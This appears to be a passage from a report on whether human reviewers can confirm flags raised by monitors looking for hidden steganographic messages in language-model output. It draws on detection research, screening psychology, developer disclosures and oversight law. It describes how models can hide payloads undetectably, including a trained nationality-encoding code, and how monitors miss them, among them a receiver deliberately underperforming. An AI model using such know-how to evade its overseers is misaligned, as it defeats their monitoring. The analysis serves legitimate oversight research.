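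Software can also compare a text with its author's habits. In *UP4LS*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) used tweets by ten celebrities to build profiles of their writing style, emotion and favourite topics. They trained detectors on data with between 50 and 500 real tweets for every stegotext, because existing detectors did much worse when stegotexts were rare. Adding the profiles raised the detectors' accuracy by 25 percent overall. But only the real tweets were written by people, so the profiles may mainly have helped the detectors recognize machine writing. The experiments didn't test a profile of a model's usual answers to one customer, which would be closer to a reviewer's problem.

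### Word probabilities and repeated questions

Most readers can't judge how likely a word was, but software can show them. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured each word by its rank among a language model's predictions, with green for the top 10, yellow for the top 100, red for the top 1,000 and purple for the rest. Thirty-five students judged five texts without the colours and then five with them, and had 90 seconds for each set. Their accuracy at telling real from machine-written text rose from 54.2 to 72.3 percent. All of them used the colours second, after a short tutorial, so some of the gain could come from practice.

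The texts in this test carried no hidden message. To look for one, a reviewer would need the probabilities from the model that wrote the text, with the same prompt and settings. Gehrmann and colleagues note that someone who has the model but not the prompt will get different probabilities. With the right prompt, the colours could reveal a code that forces improbable words, but not one that leaves the probabilities unchanged. Yan and colleagues list four of the six provably secure methods they compare as leaving the probabilities unchanged.

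A reviewer who can question the model again may learn more than they could from one text. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes statistical tests that need only a model's answers, not its probabilities or the watermark key. The tests detected most popular kinds of watermark, including SynthID-Text. Because they use many answers, they can show that a model watermarks its text but not that one flagged answer hides a message.

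### A key

Someone who holds the key can normally tell whether a text carries a hidden message or watermark, by extracting the message or counting the favoured words. But a watermark can limit what even a key holder learns from one text. Han and Hashimoto (2026) designed one for estimating how common machine-written text is without exposing individual users, described in *Reconciling Privacy with Provenance for Language Model Watermarks*.

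In one version of their method, the key labels each whole text green or red. The software always returns a green text, but returns a red one only with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise writes a new text, up to a fixed number of attempts. The watermark therefore changes the probability of any text by at most a factor of e^ε in either direction. At ε = 1, the key can multiply the odds that a flagged output is a real case by at most 2.72. In the example, that would raise the share of real cases among flagged outputs from 7.4 to at most 18 percent. The 80 percent reviewer achieves a higher share by reading.

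A key that is nearly useless for judging one text can still be useful for a collection, because the small excess of green tokens adds up over many texts. In a test with only 100 essays and ε = 2, Han and Hashimoto estimated the watermarked share with a typical error of about 11 percentage points.

### The circumstances of the request

The odds rule applies to any evidence, including evidence from outside the text. If requests from new accounts for long, pointless answers were ten times as common among the real cases as among the false alarms, finding one would raise the probability from 7.4 to 44 percent. This kind of evidence could be especially valuable because a monitor that reads only the text can't have used it already. But none of these studies measured how common such circumstances are, and a reviewer's guess could easily be wrong.

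The order of messages can also be informative. *Behavioral Security in Covert Communication Systems* (2019) compared real Twitter users with 100 invented ones, each with 100 stegotexts, and found that mood was more predictable from one tweet to the next for the real users. As with the celebrity profiles, the difference may show only that a program wrote each stegotext separately. A model's answers to unrelated requests would have no steady mood either.

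### What recipients do with the text

A hidden message usually has a purpose, so it may change what its recipient does. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose to look for this effect instead of for traces in the wording. They compare a receiver, who may know the code, with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't. Both attempt the same task with and without the suspect text. For each of them, the text's usable information is

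I = best average score with the text − best average score without it

The steganographic gap is the difference between the two:

gap = I(receiver) − I(sentinel)

If the text raises the receiver's accuracy from 50 to 90 percent and the sentinel's from 50 to 60 percent, the gap is 30 percentage points. Dividing this gap by the receiver's gain of 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, the share of the useful information that only the receiver can use.

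One experiment used summaries of loan applications. In the training data, the right decision depended entirely on whether the applicant was English or Welsh, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70 percent of the time. The researchers trained a model to hide the nationality in its summaries and to read it back. In one code, the summary always said "employment" for English applicants and "job" for Welsh ones. Either word would look normal to someone reading a single summary. As the receiver, the model made the right decision every time, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right 73 percent of the time. Across six such codes, the receiver's lead over the sentinel ranged from 27 to 52 percentage points.

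The method can work even if stegotext and covertext are statistically identical, because the receiver's advantage comes from knowing the code. Anwar and colleagues connect it to the older theory by making the task to decide whether a text carries a payload, with equal numbers of texts that do and don't. A receiver who always knows gains 50 percentage points over guessing, while the best possible sentinel gains half the total variation distance between stegotext and covertext. The normalised gap is then 1 minus that distance, so it equals 1 for a perfect code, where the distance is zero.

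A gap can also have causes other than a hidden message. One of the loan codes put headings in capitals or lower case, and its summaries were longer than the sentinel was used to. The sentinel was right only 48 percent of the time. When the researchers had it first rewrite each summary in its own style, its accuracy rose to 65 percent, so about a third of the apparent 52-point gap came from the unfamiliar style. Comparing several capable sentinels helps to distinguish a hidden message from a difference in ability.

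The choice of task matters just as much. In another experiment, the researchers scrambled the words in worked solutions but left the numbers alone. The gap was almost zero when the task was to give the answer, but large when it was to find remarks about being tested. Anwar and colleagues prove that for any finite set of tasks, some payload would produce no gap on any of them. The method also misses watermarks irrelevant to the task, messages the receiver acts on only later, and cases where the receiver deliberately does badly in the test.

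A reviewer cannot measure the gap from one flagged output, because the gap is a difference between averages over many texts, and a single right decision by the suspected receiver could be luck. Measuring it also requires having a suspected receiver that someone can test safely on the same material. The method is therefore better suited to investigating a model or a pair of models than to deciding which of 1,079 flags to confirm.

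## People who review what a machine has flagged

The calculations so far used a fixed hit rate and false-alarm rate for the reviewer. In real jobs, both rates change with how rare the targets are and with what the reviewer knows about a machine's verdict. Most of the evidence comes from security and medical screening, where people search images for targets such as weapons or tumours.

### Rare targets

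People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues described this low-prevalence effect in a 2005 paper, *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, and many laboratories have reproduced it. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) report in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* that making targets rarer can by itself raise the share missed from 10 percent to 30 or 40 percent.

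Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared how people searched for targets present about half the time with how they searched for targets present at most 30 percent of the time, usually 2 to 5 percent. People's ability to distinguish targets from non-targets (d′) hardly changed, with a standardized difference of 0.13 (95 percent confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). But they required much more evidence before reporting a rare target, a shift of 1.80 standard deviations. Publication bias may have inflated this figure, because the shift was larger in smaller studies. The shift was not reliably smaller in professionals than in novices.

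Such caution makes sense for someone who wants to make as few mistakes as possible. Suppose that suspicion scores follow two bell curves of equal width, centred at 0 for innocent cases and at d′ for targets. If p is the share of cases that contain a target, the fewest mistakes come from reporting a target only when the score exceeds

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′

With a d′ of 2 and targets in half the cases, this threshold is 1, which gives a hit rate of 84 percent and a false-alarm rate of 16 percent. If only one case in a hundred contains a target, the threshold rises to 3.3. The same observer then finds about 10 percent of the targets and is right only slightly more often than someone who never reports a target.

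The threshold rises even faster for an observer with little skill. In the previous section's example, 7.4 percent of the flagged outputs carried a payload. To be right as often as possible, a reviewer with a d′ of 0.1 would have to clear almost every flagged output.

The effect also appears in hospitals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of mammograms with cancer only from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognizing an added case as a test. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 in a laboratory session, knowing they were in a study.

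The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the laboratory. Their false-alarm rate was 20 percent in the clinic and 27 percent in the laboratory, a difference that could be due to chance. These rates imply a d′ of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, a difference that could also be due to chance, and a threshold about 0.44 standard deviations higher in the clinic. The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, but the pattern matches the laboratory experiments.

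A reviewer who scored 80 percent hits and 20 percent false alarms in a balanced test would score about 66 and 10 percent after raising their threshold by this much (0.44). Of the 1,079 flagged outputs in the earlier example, they would confirm 52 real cases and 100 innocent ones, instead of 64 and 200. The share of confirmed flags that were right would rise from 24 to 34 percent, but the reviewer would wrongly clear 28 real cases instead of 16. A balanced test would therefore overestimate how many payloads this reviewer finds at work.

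Reviewers who look for several things at once may miss the rarest most often. Stephen Mitroff and Adam Biggs studied about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a phone game in which players look for forbidden items in luggage. Players found 92 percent of the more common items but only 27 percent of the extremely rare ones, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Someone who checks flagged outputs for many kinds of misconduct may likewise give little attention to hidden messages if they have never seen one.

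### Feedback can help and hurt

Learning the right answer after each pair helped people in the Czech experiment, but this kind of feedback has a drawback when targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that people who received it after every image raised their thresholds about one standard deviation more than people who received none, probably because they kept learning that nothing was there and came to expect nothing.

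People who get no feedback can drift the other way. Caruso and colleagues cite experiments in which participants sorted items into categories without learning the right answers. As examples of one category became rarer, participants began to put items in it that they would have left out before. This drift did not appear reliably in more realistic search tasks. But a reviewer who almost never sees a hidden message and never learns which verdicts were right might start to treat ever milder oddities as signs of one.

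Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies for missed targets, including having two people search together and forcing people to answer more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback into long stretches without feedback. It also increased false alarms, as one would expect if it mainly lowered people's thresholds for reporting a target. A company could do something similar with planted stegotexts, but a lower threshold would not help a reviewer whose d′ is zero.

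### Radiologists with AI support

Breast screening also provides some of the best evidence that people and software can work well together. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system determined whether one or two radiologists would read it and helped them detect suspicious areas.

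Radiologists supported by AI detected 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8 percent with the standard procedure (p = 0.031). Both procedures correctly cleared 98.5 percent of women without cancer. These rates correspond to a d′ of about 3.0 with AI and 2.8 without it. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 percent in this rate with AI.

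At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so a person could still find a cancer that the AI had rated as unlikely. A reviewer who receives only flagged outputs can't find a hidden message that the machine missed. The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it doesn't show how much the radiologists added.

Radiologists also have the advantage that a tumour is often visible in the image, and a colleague can point to it afterwards. In Evans and colleagues' study, radiologists missed 15 cancers in the clinic. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of these, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. If a code preserved the language model's probabilities, even a more attentive reviewer would find no sign of the message in the text.

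Radiologists also train on cases with known answers, and they can eventually learn which of their verdicts were right. Gommers and colleagues could calculate a hit rate only because missed cancers grew and doctors diagnosed them later. If reviewers miss a hidden message, it may never be found, so a company that relies on them could go years without knowing their hit rate.

### Checking a flag

A smaller study more closely resembles the job of confirming or clearing a flag. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) had five radiologists and a commercial AI system mark suspicious areas on the mammograms of 220 women. Four other radiologists then reviewed the same mammograms with those marks and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. For half the cases, they knew whether the marks came from the AI or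 a colleague.

The published counts show what the second readers decided about each breast, depending on whether the first reader had flagged it:

| First reader's verdict | Breasts with cancer that the second reader called suspicious | Breasts without cancer that the second reader called suspicious |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 303 of 316 (96%) | 201 of 394 (51%) |
| Not flagged | 20 of 52 (38%) | 55 of 998 (6%) |

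As with the repeated bowel cancer tests, false alarms were much more common among cases that were already flagged. Some healthy tissue looks suspicious to everyone, and the marks may also have influenced the second readers. The counts can't separate these two causes.

On flagged breasts, the second readers' d′ was about 1.7, roughly the same as that of Meier and colleagues' annotators on single outputs. But the second readers confirmed flags so readily that a confirmation multiplied the odds of cancer by only about 1.9, while clearing a flag divided them by about 12. Confirming flags readily is sensible when a missed cancer is worse than an unnecessary follow-up. A company that accuses customers on the strength of a confirmed flag would need reviewers who confirm less readily.

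The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. Their odds of correcting a wrong verdict were about twice as high when the AI had made it. They corrected errors in 19.1 percent of the breasts they examined when they knew the AI was the first reader, and in 13.6 percent when they didn't know. But according to the paper's summary, the 13 correct flags they dismissed also came from the AI.

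They corrected 63 percent of the AI's false alarms about large, harmless calcium deposits, but only 21 percent of those about harmless masses. Knowing what a harmless feature looks like seems to be a large part of the skill of spotting false alarms.

### When people and AI decide together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (a standardized difference of 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (−0.23). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) in tasks where people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when confirming or clearing a flag.

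The result depended most on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at recognizing when to trust the machine.

They illustrate this with experiments by Cabrera and colleagues, who used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. In classifying bird pictures, the AI was right 73 percent of the time, people 81 percent and the two together 90 percent. In detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73 percent of the time, but people were right only 55 percent and the two together 69 percent.

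The hotel reviews are the closer comparison for hidden messages, because people had to judge text and were only slightly better than chance. A person who can't recognize the AI's mistakes overrides its correct verdicts as readily as its wrong ones. If the AI is right with probability a and the person reverses a random share r of its verdicts, the accuracy becomes

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r = a − r(2a − 1)

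Reversing about 9 percent of the verdicts at random would lower the accuracy from 73 to 69 percent.

Showing people an explanation of the AI's verdict or its level of confidence made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same literature and suggest this may be because only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answers. When participants received both explanations and this feedback, people and AI together tended to do better than the better of the two alone (0.3, though the interval included zero). With explanations but no feedback, they did clearly worse than the better of the two alone (−0.31).

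This comparison was between studies that did not randomly vary whether participants received feedback. Still, it suggests that highlighting the words that triggered a flag may not help a reviewer who never learns whether the flag was right. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps only if the task contains features that predict the answer. In the three studies with data on individual decisions, participants learned to follow the better-performing AI only when useful signals were available.

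### Deferring to the machine

People sometimes accept a machine's verdict despite good evidence against it, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

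| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists lost almost half of their accuracy when the suggestion was wrong. But no real AI system produced these suggestions, and the experiment was designed so that the radiologists would come to trust them before seeing wrong ones. A reviewer looking for rare payloads would more often have reason to distrust the flags, because most would be false alarms.

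The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-generated labels. Participants were less likely to correct a mistake if the correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), the paper on that experiment, recommends keeping the workload the same whatever label the AI suggests. By the same reasoning, a reviewer who can clear a flag with one click but has to write a report to confirm it will probably clear too many flags.

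However, people don't always defer too much to a machine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public. Both groups were more likely to reject correct advice from an AI than to accept incorrect advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field, while many of the other nine tested crowd workers who had little reason to check the advice.

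A warning can also help people to resist bad advice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 72 physicians worked through six cases with ChatGPT's advice, which contained serious errors in three of them. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic-light rating based on the outputs of three other language models. That half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested both aids together, so the gain may have come mostly from the case-by-case ratings.

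These findings have mixed implications for flagged text. Reviewers who defer to the monitor confirm more of its flags, both correct and mistaken, while sceptical reviewers clear more of both. Physicians can check doubtful advice against the patient's symptoms, and radiologists can look at the image again. But a reviewer who can identify hidden messages no better than chance can't tell whether they trust the monitor too much or too little.

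### What developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic both describe systems in which software reads far more activity than people could, and people review only a small part of it. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding trajectories (records of what an AI agent did during a task) over five months. OpenAI's safety oversight and security investigation teams reviewed the approximately 1,000 conversations that triggered alerts of moderate severity. Many came from employees deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level.

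OpenAI also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This is encouraging evidence that it catches behaviour employees notice, but it has little bearing on hidden messages, which employees would be unlikely to notice.

Anthropic's reviewers receive fewer cases. The blog ai.rud.is (2026), summarizing the company's August 2026 risk report, describes a second automated stage that filters out false positives and passes about 50 trajectories a week to researchers who specialize in controlling AI systems. One person working a 40-hour week could spend 48 minutes on each, compared with the 36 seconds that Wilson's judges spent on a tweet. The extra time could help a reviewer understand what an agent was trying to do, but it wouldn't help them detect a payload that leaves no trace in the wording.

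In larger searches, software has also replaced people in the second review. When Anthropic looked for unintended internet access during its tests, it scanned about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9 percent, and Claude reviewed those. Even at 36 seconds per transcript, people would have needed 92,000 hours. The search found the four known incidents, which is a useful check, but four cases are too few to estimate what share of incidents it catches.

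People sometimes review the conversations a machine has flagged. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for almost a year, until April 2026, Anthropic's filters for biological risks did not run on conversations between its models and about 50,000 outside contractors. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the records, so no flagged conversation reached a reviewer. According to *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026), Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 scan the stored conversations, then manually audited 62 that had high-risk flags and were not tests. It found none that gave an attacker usable help.

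An auditor with the right expertise can judge such a case by reading it, because dangerous instructions have to be understandable to be useful. The audit would miss a hidden message in a conversation about a harmless subject. It also covered only about one in two million conversations, so its result depends heavily on how well Claude chose them.

Reviewers can check training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, as well as individual outputs. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic says that some high-risk environments will stay paused until it has reviewed them manually. A person can examine what an environment allows a model to do without guessing what the model's text might conceal.

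Companies publish less about how cases end. Anthropic's Transparency Hub reports that the company banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of the number appealed. That percentage isn't the error rate for all bans, because people who know they did nothing wrong may be more likely to appeal, while others may open a new account instead. The figures also don't show whether a person decided each appeal or how often the decision was right.

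No AI developer has published how accurately its reviewers recognize hidden payloads. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed numbers of alerts, reviews and appeals, but not their reviewers' hit rates or false-alarm rates. Outsiders therefore can't work out how much more likely a flag is to be correct once a reviewer has confirmed it.

Developers could measure this by planting stegotexts. OpenAI's employees already trigger alerts on purpose, so mixing test cases with real ones would not be new there. In 2013, Evans and colleagues suggested using hidden test cases to check radiologists routinely. They had to invent patient names and records for each case and keep the results out of the official files. A company that controls its reviewers' queue could add test outputs much more easily.

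## Whether human review legitimizes what it cannot check

A company can truthfully state that a person checked every flagged output, even if its reviewers only guess. Critics of human oversight argue that such a check can do harm because it leads people to trust the system more and examine it less. In the example with 1,079 flagged outputs, 7.4 percent of those that a guessing reviewer clears still carry a payload, compared with about 0.02 percent of the outputs that the monitor never flagged. Anyone who treats a cleared output like an unflagged one underestimates the risk by a factor of more than 350.

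### Green's case against human oversight

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, makes this argument about public agencies, which use algorithms to help decide, for example, whether to release a defendant before trial or investigate a family for child neglect. Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, does. Fourteen emphasize that people must keep the discretion to overrule the algorithm. The other seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines the term precisely.

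Green argues that none of these rules offers reliable protection. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. Discretion to overrule the algorithm helps only if people overrule its mistakes, and often they don't. Police in London believed that a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States frequently overruled recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates. In some experiments, explaining the algorithm to people increased their trust in its wrong recommendations.

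Green says part of the problem is that agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their employees, then expect those employees to notice its mistakes. Green writes that the "vast majority" of research suggests people can't oversee algorithms reliably. This fits the search for well-hidden messages, where people's unaided accuracy is close to chance, but it is too sweeping for human oversight in general. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people alone outperformed the AI.

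Green's second claim is that ineffective oversight makes people accept systems they would otherwise question. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, as long as the judges used their own discretion. The court knew of concerns about errors and bias in such programs and relied on judges to deal with them. It also upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use the scores if they aren't allowed to change any sentence, and that the court should have looked harder at their accuracy if they are.

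Green doesn't want to leave these decisions to algorithms alone, but would presume that human oversight doesn't work until there is evidence that it does. An agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm and show that the planned oversight works. The public or a democratically accountable body would then have to approve the plan. To provide the evidence, researchers would test how people work with the algorithm, first with ordinary people in a laboratory and then with the professionals who would do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring the results.

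For hidden payloads, this would mean measuring reviewers' hit rates and false-alarm rates on planted texts before anyone relied on their verdicts. But a good result would address only part of the criticism. Green argues that even perfect oversight can legitimize a system that people oppose for other reasons, such as surveillance. Customers who don't want a company to read their conversations would have just as much reason to object if its reviewers were accurate.

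### Blame without control

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can take the blame for failures they could do little to prevent. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame when it fails, which protects the system and draws attention away from the people who designed or manage it.

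One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. But their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which was misleading because that tank stayed full. The plant's managers had also known about a clogged pipe for weeks and kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

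A reviewer who has only the text also has no indicator of whether it carries a hidden message. In the earlier example, a reviewer who can only guess will wrongly clear about 40 real cases, however conscientious they are. If a hidden message in a text that was cleared later causes harm, the company's records will show who cleared it. The company chose the monitor, its threshold and the time available for each text, but those choices may attract less attention than the reviewer's decision.

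Green describes a case closer to reviewing flags, in which Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the detective and commanding officer faced discipline. Yet the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, slightly more often than the monitor's flags in the earlier example (93 percent). Some of the blame was fair, because the match was clearly wrong and a more careful investigation could have prevented the arrest. But a reviewer has no comparable way to notice a payload that leaves no trace in the wording.

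Elish and Green chose these cases to illustrate their arguments, so the cases don't show how often operators take the blame for other people's decisions.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, as amended in July 2026). This oversight is meant to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. As far as is "appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override the output or stop the system.

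A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product regulated under the laws listed in the Act's Annex I, or because it is put to a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, recruitment or judging whether someone is creditworthy. The Act regulates general-purpose language models in a separate chapter. A company therefore doesn't fall under Article 14 merely because it reviews a chatbot's flagged outputs.

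The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amendment postponing them came into force six days earlier. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives new dates of 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, only one had appeared, on quality management.

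Article 14 also requires developers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal implications of this wording. Awareness may not be enough, since Green cites research in which automation bias persisted after people were trained and explicitly told to verify the machine's output.

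The requirement is stricter for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration, border and asylum uses. This makes sense for faces because people can compare them. If two reviewers were guessing about hidden messages, requiring both to agree would reduce the number of confirmed flags without making them more likely to be right.

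Hidden messages could matter under Article 14, although it doesn't mention them. In Anwar and colleagues' loan experiment, a model's summaries secretly revealed whether applicants were English or Welsh. A lender's system that did this would probably count as high-risk, and discrimination by nationality could violate a fundamental right. An overseer who read one summary would understand every word without learning that it revealed the applicant's nationality. Reading alone therefore can't ensure that people interpret such output correctly.

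Still, Article 14 probably doesn't require overseers to detect a message that no reader could detect. It limits their tasks to what is appropriate and proportionate, and it refers to the interpretation tools available. A developer could come closer to meeting it by telling overseers that reading won't reveal a well-hidden message, a limitation they are supposed to understand, and by giving them a better test. In the loan example, overseers could compare decisions about English and Welsh applicants with similar finances. They could also override a decision or stop the system without finding the code. Most of the standards are unfinished, so it is uncertain how regulators will interpret these duties.

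### Whether people trust a reviewed decision more

Green's second claim assumes that people accept a decision more readily if a human has overseen it. Several experiments support this assumption, although none involved hidden messages.

In *Governing algorithmic decisions*, Waldman and Martin (2022) asked 294 crowd workers to each read 30 short descriptions of government decisions made by an algorithm. The workers rated how far they agreed that each decision was legitimate, on a slider from −100 to +100. The descriptions varied independently in the type of decision, the data, the oversight and the share of decisions that were wrong (10 to 50 percent). Another 305 people rated similar decisions made by humans.

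Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, had 1,598 crowd workers rate the fairness of decisions about police searches, school admissions and where to settle refugees, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each participant read about only one of four procedures. The average ratings in the two studies were:

| Who decides | Legitimacy (Waldman and Martin) | Fairness (Hermstrüwer and Langenbach) |
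| --- | --- | --- |
| People alone | −8.72 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm with a human overseer | 8.94 | – |
| Person who always makes their own analysis as well as using the algorithm | – | 5.20 |
| Person who usually just follows the algorithm | – | 4.84 |
| Algorithm, with a notice to citizens | −3.86 | – |
| Algorithm alone | −26.39 | 4.64 |

In Waldman and Martin's statistical model, an overseer raised the rating by 34 points compared with an algorithm with neither an overseer nor a notice. Every additional 10 percentage points of wrong decisions lowered the rating by about 11 points. An algorithm with an overseer that was wrong 40 percent of the time would therefore seem about as legitimate as one without an overseer that was wrong 10 percent of the time. The descriptions mentioned only that the organization had hired a professional to oversee the decision, not what this person did or whether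 it helped.

Compared with a notice alone, the overseer added about 19 points for parole decisions but only 2 for decisions about which potholes to fix. So people found oversight most reassuring for some of the decisions where mistakes matter most. However, the participants weren't a representative sample, and they judged imaginary cases.

Hermstrüwer and Langenbach's participants cared how much work the person did. They rated full review 0.56 points fairer than the algorithm alone, but review by a person who usually just followed the algorithm only 0.20 points fairer. The smaller difference is statistically significant (p = 0.031), though only about 0.13 standard deviations, which suggests that even a largely nominal review can make a procedure seem slightly fairer.

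Participants also expected full review to be the most accurate procedure, although the descriptions gave no accuracy figures. This expectation accounted for much of full review's advantage over people deciding alone. If people approve of review because they think it catches mistakes, their approval is misplaced when review can't catch them. But participants disliked fully automatic decisions even after the researchers took expected accuracy into account, so they seem to value human involvement for other reasons too.

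Other studies found similar but less consistent results. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), average trust in a commenter was 3.69 with a human label and 2.93 with an AI label. Two labels that combined human and AI scored 3.39 and 3.06, and the lower score was not clearly higher than the AI label's. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), a review, describes a study in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, but people still preferred purely human ones.

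Human involvement can also reduce trust. *Power in the Loop*, an August 2026 conference paper, examines China's COVID-19 health codes, which combined an algorithm's risk assessment with decisions by officials. When respondents considered a quarantine decision they were confident was mistaken, they were less likely to call it reasonable if officials had been involved than if a computer model had made it alone. Ethnic minorities, women and people registered as rural residents were especially likely to see the automated decision as more legitimate, perhaps because they expected officials to treat them unfairly. Users who distrust a company's reviewers might react similarly when a monitor wrongly flags their texts.

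Detailed information about oversight may not reassure people either. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research on news readers who saw detailed disclosures about AI use, human oversight and accountability. They checked sources more often but trusted the news less. Because the disclosures covered several subjects, the information about human oversight may not have caused the loss of trust.

### What review can do without detection

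Reviewers can be useful even if they can't recognize a hidden message. Some false alarms have an obvious explanation, such as a user's request for a poem whose lines begin with certain letters. Suppose such requests explain 60 percent of the 999 false alarms in the earlier example but are present in only 10 percent of the 80 real cases. If a reviewer clears all of these outputs, 72 real cases and about 400 false alarms remain. The reviewer has raised the share of real cases from 7.4 to 15 percent just by reading the requests. The gain would shrink if senders learned to ask for poems as cover.

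There is some evidence that people can correct an algorithm in this way. Green acknowledges an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which child welfare workers overrode many errors by an algorithm that predicts risks to children. Case workers can ask about a family's circumstances, just as a reviewer can look at what a user requested.

Review also gives people a way to appeal. Twelve of the laws in Green's survey let people ask for a human to reconsider an automated decision. A user who lost an account over a strange text could explain where the odd words came from, and a reviewer could check the explanation without knowing anything about steganography. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a Belgian experiment whose researchers suggest that appeals and more human involvement could improve people's views of government AI. Green objects that appeals burden people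 already harmed by a decision, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to appeal. That is a good reason not to rely on appeals alone, but abolishing them would leave those people worse off.

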